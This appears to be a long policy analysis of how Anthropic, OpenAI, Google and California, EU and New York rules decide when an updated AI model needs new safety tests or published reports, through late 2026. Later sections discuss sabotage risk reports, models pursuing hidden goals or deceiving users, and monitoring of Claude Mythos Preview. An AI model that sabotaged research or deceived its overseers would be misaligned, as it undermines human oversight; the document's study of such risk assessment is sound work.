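Google repeated the argument in December. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) calls the model less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, Google's best model of the previous month, and relies on the larger model's results. It also reports that 3 Flash "significantly outperforms" Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model of the previous spring, on a range of benchmarks. Google chose the comparison with 3 Pro, which is the more relevant one as long as the tests of 3 Pro were good. It had also built 3 Flash on 3 Pro, which makes an unexpected new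 skill less likely.

But the larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, had set off Google's early warning for cyberattacks, and Google cleared it only after harder tests. The model card for 3 Flash says that 3 Pro reached no critical level but omits the early warning. A short run of the early warning tests on 3 Flash would have shown whether it came as close to a critical level.

xAI had used a similar comparison, with Grok 4, to defend its release of Grok Code Fast 1 in August.

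### What an outsider could check

The table covers the ten releases for which the main facts of the decision appear above. A dash marks a point not covered here.

| Release (2025) | Compared with | Reason given | Tests of the model itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | – | frontier model | full, with human trials | ASL-2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | – | – | four risk areas | no critical level reached |
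| GPT-4.1, April | GPT-4o (launch page) | not a frontier model | no system card | – |
| Claude Opus 4, May | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | frontier model | full, with human trials | ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | frontier model | full | ASL-2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, June | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | less capable | relied on larger model | critical level unlikely |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August | Claude Opus 4 | met neither condition | automated, voluntary | ASL-3 as a precaution |
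| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | not "notably more capable" | automated | ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October | mainly Claude Sonnet 4 | smaller class of model | automated | ASL-2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December | Gemini 3 Pro | less capable | relied on larger model | critical level unlikely |

In six of the ten cases, the developer gave a reason for doing or publishing less than it did for its strongest models, but none of these reasons included a measured amount of change. Of the three developers, only Anthropic still used a numerical trigger when it made these decisions. For Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, it quoted the numbers in the rule but not the number it had measured for each model.

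Outsiders could not work out the missing figure. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies on what they disclose, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for both the compute used in its final training run and the total including experiments. Even if a developer published those figures, they would cover only physical compute, not the tasks and baseline behind an estimate of effective compute.

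Readers could test some of the claims in other ways. Anyone with access to both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro can run public benchmarks to see whether the smaller model is generally weaker, although the results won't show whether it is weaker at virology or hacking. Readers can use Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5 to compare each model with one that had been through the full process. The claim about GPT-4.1 was the hardest to test, because no measurement can show whether a model is "frontier" until someone defines the word.

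The missing number mattered most for the Sonnet 4.5 decision. Readers could see that the model had improved on several dangerous-capability tests and that the limit was fourfold, but they could not tell whether Anthropic had measured 1.5x or 3.9x. The decision would have been routine at 1.5x, but if the result was 3.9x, a slightly different choice of tasks could have led to a comprehensive assessment, with human trials and outside experts.

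## 2025 to 2026: what must be published once a change counts

In 2025, developers usually had no duty to explain why they judged that a model had changed too little to need full testing. What they published depended on their own frameworks, and most of the promises in these applied only to models that had met the trigger. Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish safety information about every new frontier model and every "substantially modified" one. The European Union has similar duties, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. None of these rules gives a figure for how much change counts.

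### The companies' own promises

Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, the full Capability Report stayed inside the company. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to release the model, they shared the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The public got a summary "when we deploy a model", so the summary was due at release. For a model that it kept to itself or released only to a few users, Anthropic expected to give the evaluation details to a US government agency instead.

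A model that was not "notably more capable" needed no comprehensive assessment, so there was no Capability Report to summarise. A separate clause required model cards for "significant new models", but Anthropic did not define "significant" or say that the evaluations in a card had to include dangerous-capability tests. The scores it published for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore went beyond what it had promised. Anthropic replaced these arrangements in February 2026, when it introduced periodic Risk Reports.

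In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to publish test results only for "major deployments", a phrase it did not define, and it set no deadline. For those deployments, it has to disclose what it tested, how the model did in each risk area and why it deployed the model. If the model is above a High threshold, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards. The Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, which go to the Safety Advisory Group, are internal, although employees can ask for a summary.

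A deployment can be covered without being major. If an update brings an unexpected jump in capability, staff have to test it and write a Capabilities Report, but OpenAI could decide that the launch is too small to publish anything about. OpenAI's separate promise to publish results with each frontier model release applies to new models but not to updates. If a model isn't covered at all, as OpenAI maintained about GPT-4.1, the framework doesn't require any document.

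Google made a narrower written promise in version 2.0 of its framework. It aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This did not cover models that Google had tested and cleared. In practice, Google publishes model cards and sometimes a longer safety report, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro. But in 2025 it could largely choose when to publish them, and the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out late.

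### California's SB 53

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a "transparency report" before or at the same time as it deploys either a new frontier model or a version of an older one that counts as "substantially modified". A system card or model card meets this requirement if it contains the required information.

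SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not its developer has a stronger one. The argument OpenAI used for GPT-4.1 therefore no longer works for models above that limit. If GPT-4.1 had exceeded the limit and come out in 2026, OpenAI would have had to publish a report on launch day. Outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the model exceeded the limit, because OpenAI does not disclose how much compute it uses to train its models.

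The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so an update can carry a model over the limit. Take a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and 1.5 × 10²⁵ of post-training, which together fall just short. Another 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would make it a frontier model:

(8 + 1.5 + 1) × 10²⁵ = 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations

The last round added only about a tenth to the total, but the developer would presumably have to treat the result as a new frontier model. The law firm Cooley's comparison of New York's and California's rules, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), warns developers about this possibility.

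Every frontier developer's report must give basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only a "large" developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates' revenue, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

The assessments in a transparency report are ones the company carried out under its own framework, because SB 53 does not prescribe any tests. If that framework lets staff skip the tests for a new model that resembles the last one, the report can be on time and accurate but contain no new results. Readers could at least notice the omission in the report, whereas they had no such document for GPT-4.1.

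SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" either. Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", which means the company sets the trigger for its own legal duty. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so for them the phrase has only its ordinary meaning.

One argument for leaving the definition to developers is that OpenAI and Google each abandoned their compute multiples within a year and a half, and a number in a statute would have been harder to replace. The drawback is that two companies could make the same change to similar models and only one would have to report it.

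SB 53 makes it harder for a company to ignore its own definition. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, if a large developer breaks its own framework or fails to publish a compliant report. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found changes in Anthropic's second policy that the company's own account of it left out, and SB 53 would now require a public reason for changes like those.

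The same penalty gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague triggers. If a large developer put a three-month interval in its SB 53 framework today, a three-day overrun like Anthropic's in 2024 could be a violation. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to test after any "material" change. The $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, so the prospect of a public lawsuit probably matters more.

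Under SB 53, a model counts as deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception could cover a preview released mostly for testing. If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the outcome of a dispute over its late model card might have depended on whether the March release was a test or a launch. Developers do not have to publish a report on models that only their own staff use. But a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

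From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers it covers. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model falls within those definitions. The list of definitions to review does not include "substantially modified".

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers can use the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

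The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk, a limit one-tenth of California's. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the limit within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the limit.

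As METR noted in its comparison, the code lets companies choose the trigger points for their lighter tests. Each company must describe and justify its choice in its framework. A company must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

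Unlike California's transparency report, which is public, the resulting document, called a Model Report, goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers publish a summary only when this is needed to reduce risk, so the AI Office may have a detailed account of an update that the public doesn't know about.

The code requires less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer must demonstrate the similarity, partly by showing comparable performance on benchmarks. It then doesn't have to publish a summary, and it can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

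Google made a looser version of this argument in 2025, when it cleared Gemini 2.5 Flash as "less capable" than 2.5 Pro without publishing a benchmark comparison of the two. The EU route is better because it requires evidence. But the comparison's reliability depends on the benchmarks used, and general ones could miss a difference like Claude Haiku 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4 on one virology task.

### New York's RAISE Act

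New York's governor signed a first version of the state's AI safety law in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same trigger as California's SB 53, word for word, and the same launch-day deadline. It also leaves large developers to explain when a model is "substantially modified", but requires them to do so "in detail", a phrase that is not in SB 53.

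The Act was not yet in force in early December 2026. Public.Law's copy of the codified text, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked on 24 October, still gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

The amendments removed two provisions that would have made a developer's decision about an update easier to challenge. The original version required a yearly independent audit of compliance. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, even if they used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Act now excludes distilled models that don't pass 10²⁶ operations themselves, even if they have most of the frontier model's abilities.

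The amendments also let a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the Act, a power that California lacks, and consider further publication requirements. The office could set a single definition of "substantially modified" for every developer. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The future of both state laws depends partly on Congress. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

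### How OpenAI and Anthropic turned the law into company rules

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements in one document. OpenAI says it applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. The new framework covers whatever models the laws cover, while the Preparedness Framework does not depend on compute limits.

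Under the new framework, staff record their risk assessment in a single report, which serves as the Model Report in Europe and the transparency report in California. OpenAI also publishes details in a system card or a similar document at launch. The rule for updates closely follows the EU code. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, staff complete a new risk assessment and then update the report "as appropriate". OpenAI gives three examples of what could undermine the case:

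- further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities
- a new use or integration materially increases the risk
- a serious incident occurs

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe.

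The first of these exceptions has a sensible baseline, which is the last report. If two small updates each raise a model's score on a cyber test by eight points, neither gain may look material on its own, but staff have to consider the full 16 points at the six-month review. The exception for an upcoming model is weaker, because a company that releases a better model every few weeks could use the exception at every review, and the older model might stay on sale with an outdated report.

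OpenAI's commitment to run lighter tests is weaker than the code's. Signatories to the code "will" run them at their chosen trigger points, but OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" do so, for example when it releases an updated model. xAI's framework of June 2026 also makes its smaller evaluations optional in much the same circumstances. Google's rule of April 2026 resembles the code too, in that a material improvement matters only if it could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. The most likely explanation is that all three companies consulted the European code while drafting.

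The framework addresses California's SB 53 less completely. OpenAI's rule for updating reports applies only to models "subject to the EU AI Act", and the document does not state how OpenAI decides that a model has been substantially modified for the purposes of SB 53. The law requires an explicit description, although OpenAI could argue that its test for a material change in capability is enough. A large developer that publishes a non-compliant framework can be fined.

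Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. The compliance framework covers weapons, sabotage, loss of control and cyberattacks. Version 2.2 of the scaling policy had no capability threshold for cyber risk. The two documents can also impose different requirements on the same model. If Anthropic had released a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026, it could have judged that the model was not "notably more capable" and skipped the comprehensive assessment. It would still have had to publish a transparency report on launch day if the model was over the compute limit.

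### A mid-cycle update with better cyber skills

In a hypothetical case, a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, fully tests it and releases it on 1 September 2026. It plans to release an update under the same name on 15 December. Staff have done no new pretraining, but they have used 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 1% of the original total, for reinforcement learning on software-security tasks. The model now solves 55% of a set of hard hacking challenges, up from 30%, while its general benchmark scores have barely changed. It has not reached a new capability threshold.

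The table applies each rule to this update, including two company policies that had lapsed by then.

| Rule | Document required | Who receives it | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (until February 2026) | probably none | – | under fourfold effective compute; under six months |
| Google, version 2.0 (until September 2025) | none | – | no critical level reached |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capabilities Report, if the update is covered | Safety Advisory Group; the public if the deployment is "major" | whether the update could reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not addressed |
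| California, SB 53 | transparency report, if "substantially modified" | the public | the developer's own definition |
| EU code | updated Model Report, if the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined | AI Office; the public only if needed | the reasoning in the September report |
| New York, RAISE Act | none until 1 January 2027, then as in California | the public | the release date |

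Anthropic's old policy is the clearest on this point. It promised to document notable cyber results "alongside" the Capability Reports, but this update would not have produced a report, because Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining, which has not changed, and only three and a half months have passed. Anthropic also hoped to publish news of its cyber work about every six months, so it might have published the gain later.

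Whether OpenAI would count the update depends partly on what staff expected. Its example of a covered update is one with "unexpectedly significant" gains, and a team that trains a model on security tasks expects it to improve at them. The general rule could still apply if the model now has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no Safeguards Report addresses. If OpenAI had already classed the September model as High for cyber risk and written such a report, only the Critical threshold would remain. Even if staff tested the update, OpenAI could decide that releasing it under an existing name was not a major deployment.

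Under SB 53, the developer is certainly deploying the model, so its duty to publish depends on whether the model counts as "substantially modified". A definition based on compute would exclude the update, which added only 1%. A definition based on capability in each risk area would probably include it, since the success rate has nearly doubled. If the company's framework contains no definition, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the ordinary meaning of the words covers a large gain in one dangerous skill. SB 53 also leaves open whether to compare the update with the September model or with the latest version, so a developer that released the same gain in five small steps might never have to report it.

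Under the EU code, what the developer must do depends on the argument in its September report. If it accepted the cyber risk because the model failed most of the hard challenges, a score of 55% removes that reason, and the developer needs a new assessment and an updated report. If it relied on monitoring and account checks that would stop even a much stronger model from causing harm, that argument may still hold. The developer probably can't use the lighter route, because a model that solves 25 percentage points more of the challenges does not have comparable performance on that benchmark. Under OpenAI's version of the rule, a developer that decided in December not to update the report would have to reconsider at the six-month review in March 2027.

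If the release is delayed from 15 December to 5 January, the New York rule applies as well. The developer could satisfy both states with a single report, but if it decided that the update was not substantial, it would have to be able to defend that decision to two attorneys general.

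## 2026: Anthropic separates risk reporting from model releases

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. These reports assess whether a model might undermine an organisation that relies on it, deliberately or by mistake, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The rule about "notably more capable" models still determined when Anthropic had to do a comprehensive assessment.

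Anthropic made the promise because it was struggling to apply one of its capability thresholds. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, version 2.2 of its policy required the company to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. In a note of 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out confidently required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The sabotage report it published on Opus 4.6 the same day covered much of what the threshold would have required, so Anthropic was not relying entirely on its judgment that the model fell short.

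The promise was also unusual in keeping the comparison model fixed: Anthropic would always compare new models with Opus 4.5, no matter how many it had released since. Once one flagship clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, every stronger one would too, so the vagueness of "clearly" mattered only for the first model or two.

### Reports on a calendar

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic specified that these reports, unlike system cards, would not accompany each new model. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk.

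Each report must address four dangers: people with basic technical training making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, better-resourced groups making new kinds, sabotage by models in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The list does not include cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in its separate compliance framework for California. For each danger, the company must describe its evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks.

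Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. It rated the risk from new kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks as very low.

The February report shows one advantage of reporting on a schedule. For known kinds of weapon, Anthropic analysed both Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the previous May. It chose Sonnet 4 because that was its most capable model with only the lighter ASL-2 protections. An old model with weak safeguards can pose more risk than a new one with strong safeguards, and a trigger that applies only to new models would not prompt a review of the old one.

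Events can also change the level of risk between releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic's second report raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. A rule based on releases would require no new report during such a pause, but Anthropic's next Risk Report is still due by about mid-February 2027.

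### What Anthropic still has to test

Version 3 has no numerical trigger for new evaluations. Anthropic removed both earlier triggers, a fourfold increase in effective compute and six months of accumulated elicitation. The remaining numbers are deadlines for documents, such as the three to six months between Risk Reports and a 30-day limit for analysing an internal model that poses much greater risk.

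The policy now requires testing only through its rules on what a Risk Report must contain. For every model in scope, Anthropic must document the results of capability evaluations and alignment evaluations, which examine how a model tends to behave. Anthropic also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. The policy doesn't specify which tests to run, when to run them, or how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities. Version 2 had set minimum standards for this last step, known as elicitation.

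Version 3 also does not require fresh results for each report. Suppose Anthropic tests a model in January, releases it in February, and uses the January scores in a March report. If the model is still available in September, the next report has to cover it again, but Anthropic could reuse the January scores even if customers have since found better ways to use the model. The old six-month condition was meant to catch such gains. A careful author would retest the model or explain why the old scores still hold, but the policy leaves that choice to Anthropic.

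Testing is also less closely tied to release. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant deployment decisions, based on the company's risk assessments, and Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is a big enough improvement. For smaller improvements, the policy does not explicitly require dangerous-capability tests before release.

Anthropic has continued to run such tests. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, includes expert testing sessions and human trials in virology. Anthropic also ran evaluations under the policy before releasing the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

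### How the comparison changed

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than certain earlier models. It has revised the policy four times since February, and the revisions changed which earlier models it uses for this comparison.

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Changed in |
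|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between Risk Reports | three to six months | three to six months | – |
| Public models a report covers | all those deployed at publication | all those deployed on a coverage date up to 30 days earlier | 3.4 |
| Condition for a separate analysis | "significantly more capable" | "significantly more capable" | – |
| Comparison models | "any of the models covered in the most recent Risk Report" | "all models" whose weapons, misalignment or automated-research risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | probably 3.3 |
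| What Anthropic publishes | how the model changes the Risk Report's analysis | the model's relevant risks, such as how it changes earlier analyses | probably 3.3 |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | – |

In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic kept the rule for public models and adjusted the one for internal models. Version 3.2 dealt with oversight. The changelog describes version 3.3, from 26 May, as refining the approach to these separate analyses and lists no such change for version 3.4. The new comparison set therefore most likely dates from May.

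The change from "any" to "all" removes an ambiguity. "More capable than any" of a group of models could mean more capable than every one of them or, read very literally, more capable than just one. The second reading would have covered almost every release, since a Risk Report includes old and small models.

More importantly, the baseline can now move between Risk Reports. Suppose staff rate models on a general scale and treat a gain of five points as significant. Model A, at 100, is the strongest model in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic then releases model B at 103, with a system card that analyses its risks, and model C at 106. Under version 3.0, staff compare C with A, find a gain of six points and publish a discussion. Under version 3.4, they compare C with B, find a gain of three and don't have to publish anything. If they publish nothing about C's risks, B remains the baseline, so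 the next model, D at 109, shows a gain of six points and needs an analysis.

Gains therefore can't build up forever without a published analysis. The new rule also spares Anthropic some repetition. Under the old wording, if B had been a big advance and Anthropic had already published a discussion of it, an equally capable C would still have needed its own discussion, because the latest Risk Report covered neither model.

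Anthropic has set no minimum for what counts as having "publicly analyzed" a model's risks, so a few paragraphs in a system card might be enough to make B the new baseline. Anthropic also joins the risk areas with "or", so a model whose card covers only weapons could, on a literal reading, become the baseline for a later model that is much better at sabotage.

The comparison set can include models the public has never used. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Model 2, an internal model that appears to be stronger than Mythos 5. A new public model could therefore be much stronger than any model available to customers and still not meet the condition.

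Unlike the rule for internal models, which is based on risk, the rule for public models is based on capability. If Anthropic released a model that was no more capable than the last but more inclined to deceive its users, the rule would not require a separate analysis, even though such an analysis is supposed to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Anthropic would still have to cover the model's behaviour in the next Risk Report.

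That report may now come later. Suppose Anthropic sets a coverage date of 1 January, releases a slightly better model on 2 January and publishes the report on 31 January. Version 3.0 would have required the report to include the new model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can leave it out and may not publish the next report until 31 July, almost seven months after the release.

Anthropic said it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, which is harder if authors have to incorporate last-minute changes. Publishing the reports separately from model releases is a reasonable tradeoff for a minor update, but a major update would still need its own analysis.

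Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 and still lists version 3.4 as current, so the July wording remains in force.

### Anthropic's capability index

The policy does not define "significantly more capable". The closest published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The policy does not mention the index, so no specific increase in score requires Anthropic to publish anything.

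Epoch AI designed the original index to compare models that have taken different tests. A simple average can't do this, because many old models never took the newer tests, while new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. The index instead uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability:

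expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the results at once. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two, so the index can compare an early model with a recent one even if they share no benchmark.

This procedure determines the distances between models, but Epoch AI chose the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between them. The two models came out about fourteen months apart, so at that pace a point represents roughly three weeks of progress. GPT-5's score is 15% higher, but that doesn't mean it is 15% more capable, because Epoch AI could just as well have put the two models at 30 and 50.

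Anthropic applies the method to its own collection of benchmark results. Its scores may differ from Epoch AI's because the estimates depend on which models and benchmarks are included.

A one-point rise on the index doesn't always change a benchmark score by the same amount. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a rise from 150 to 155 takes a model's expected score from 50% to 73%, while a rise from 170 to 175 takes it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. In that higher range, a few badly worded questions could hide the whole improvement, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

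A trigger based on the index would avoid one problem with effective compute, because nobody would have to estimate how a model built with older methods would have performed. The index would also register gains from reasoning and post-training if benchmark results reflected them. But like effective compute, it reduces many abilities to one number, so a large gain in virology or hacking might add less than a point.

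The index is better suited to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In version 3.4, a model crosses this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to cross it is for AI's "aggregate capabilities" to start improving twice as fast, if automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. If models had been gaining 12 points a year on the index, they would have to gain 24. Staff could look for this change in the graph's slope without deciding what any single score meant for safety.

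Since July, Anthropic has compared the new rate of progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models. If AI tools only kept progress from slowing, the threshold would not be met.

### Anthropic's reasons and what it gave up

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

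That last point is a good argument for separating the most thorough analysis from individual releases. If a trial takes longer than the time between two releases, requiring one for every release will either delay the release or lead to a worse trial. A report published every few months can include evidence that takes longer to gather, once it is available.

Anthropic also cited slow government action and the possibility that one company could not achieve some of the safeguards it might need at higher levels. It could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

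None of this explains why Anthropic dropped its evaluation trigger, and the announcement does not mention the fourfold rule or the six-month condition. Uncertainty about what test results mean is a reason to avoid fixed pass marks, and effective compute was hard to measure, but neither problem affects a six-month schedule. Anthropic could still have committed to retesting its strongest public model every six months and publishing the results in its Risk Reports.

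Anthropic argued in 2024 that fixed thresholds help staff resist pressure to relax their standards. The "significantly more capable" test gives them less protection from that pressure. The policy doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a model meets the test, doesn't require a record when the answer is no, and has no rule for borderline cases. The Responsible Scaling Officer can settle questions of interpretation, as under version 2.

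On the other hand, outsiders can see whether a Risk Report is late, whereas they could not check whether a model had reached the fourfold threshold. The reports also cover releases that did not meet the old trigger. A model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would now have to appear in the next Risk Report, however small its improvement.

No finding in a Risk Report automatically stops a release. This may make the reports more honest, because staff have a reason to soften a bad finding if it would block a launch. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic can use a report to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to carry on. But the main protection is then Anthropic's candour, which readers have to judge from a partly redacted document.

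The August report provides some evidence on this. The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of periodic reports but, after reading it, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "It turns out I was wrong." Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. The post's favourable verdict depended, however, on the assumption that the company was not silently leaving out the worst of it.

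An outside reviewer with access to the full text could test that assumption. Anthropic must commission such a review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, which GovAI calls a very high bar. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to ask for one.

According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article citing the Financial Times, Anthropic announced by mid-November that it had activated part of the policy. The article also reports that the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. If the activated part was the automated-research threshold, outside review is now compulsory for any heavily redacted report on a model that reaches it. The policy would still not set a deadline for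 retesting the model.

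## 2026: trigger decisions for named releases

In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview "significantly more capable" than any earlier model and published a separate analysis of its risks. It judged that several later releases did not surpass its strongest existing model. OpenAI and Google did not have to make such a comparison for their new flagship models. In November, Anthropic told investors that the company had met its threshold for automated research, a day after reporting that its newest model had not.

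### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, shortly before it added "significantly more capable" to its policy. At the time, Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for any model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It dropped the word "clearly" when it restated the promise in the Opus 4.6 system card, so nobody had to decide how large the improvement was. The report came out shortly after the launch, so customers were using the model before the public could read the analysis.

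Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 put the risk at "very low but not negligible", partly because Anthropic considered the model similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capability. Customers had used Opus 4.5 widely without anyone seeing signs that it was pursuing hidden goals, and Anthropic treated this as evidence about the new model. It acknowledged that this reasoning works only if the earlier model is "not dramatically less capable".

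Opus 4.6 therefore had to be better than Opus 4.5 to need a report, but close enough to it for the report to be reassuring. It was plausibly both. A bigger improvement would make a new analysis more necessary but the comparison with the previous model less useful.

Anthropic's February Risk Report also covered Opus 4.6, and argued that the risk of catastrophe from that model or a weaker one automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. This criticism of the argument doesn't imply that METR thought the risk was high.

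### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, called the model significantly more capable than any before it and said the gap between it and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases.

In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability. In the Mythos Preview report, it wrote "hours or days". Staff also gave Mythos Preview more freedom to work without supervision. Anthropic's introduction to the update gives no figure for the improvement, and a figure could not have settled whether the improvement was significant, because the policy doesn't define "significantly".

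The size of the improvement weakened the argument Anthropic had used in February. Anthropic now gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models. It also had less confidence in experiments in which researchers had found it hard to train models to misbehave consistently or subtly, because those experiments had used much weaker models. Anthropic relied partly on better monitoring and testing instead, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

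The update disclosed errors in Anthropic's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think they created significant risk with this model, but wrote that the same standard of work would be insufficient for more capable models. Readers could not have learned this from benchmark scores alone, which is a good argument for requiring a written risk analysis after large improvements.

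Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group of customers, so the update omitted risks from outside use. It covered six ways the model might cause harm, all through the model's work at Anthropic. The Opus 4.6 report had covered eight, including sabotage of research at other AI companies and of decisions in major governments.

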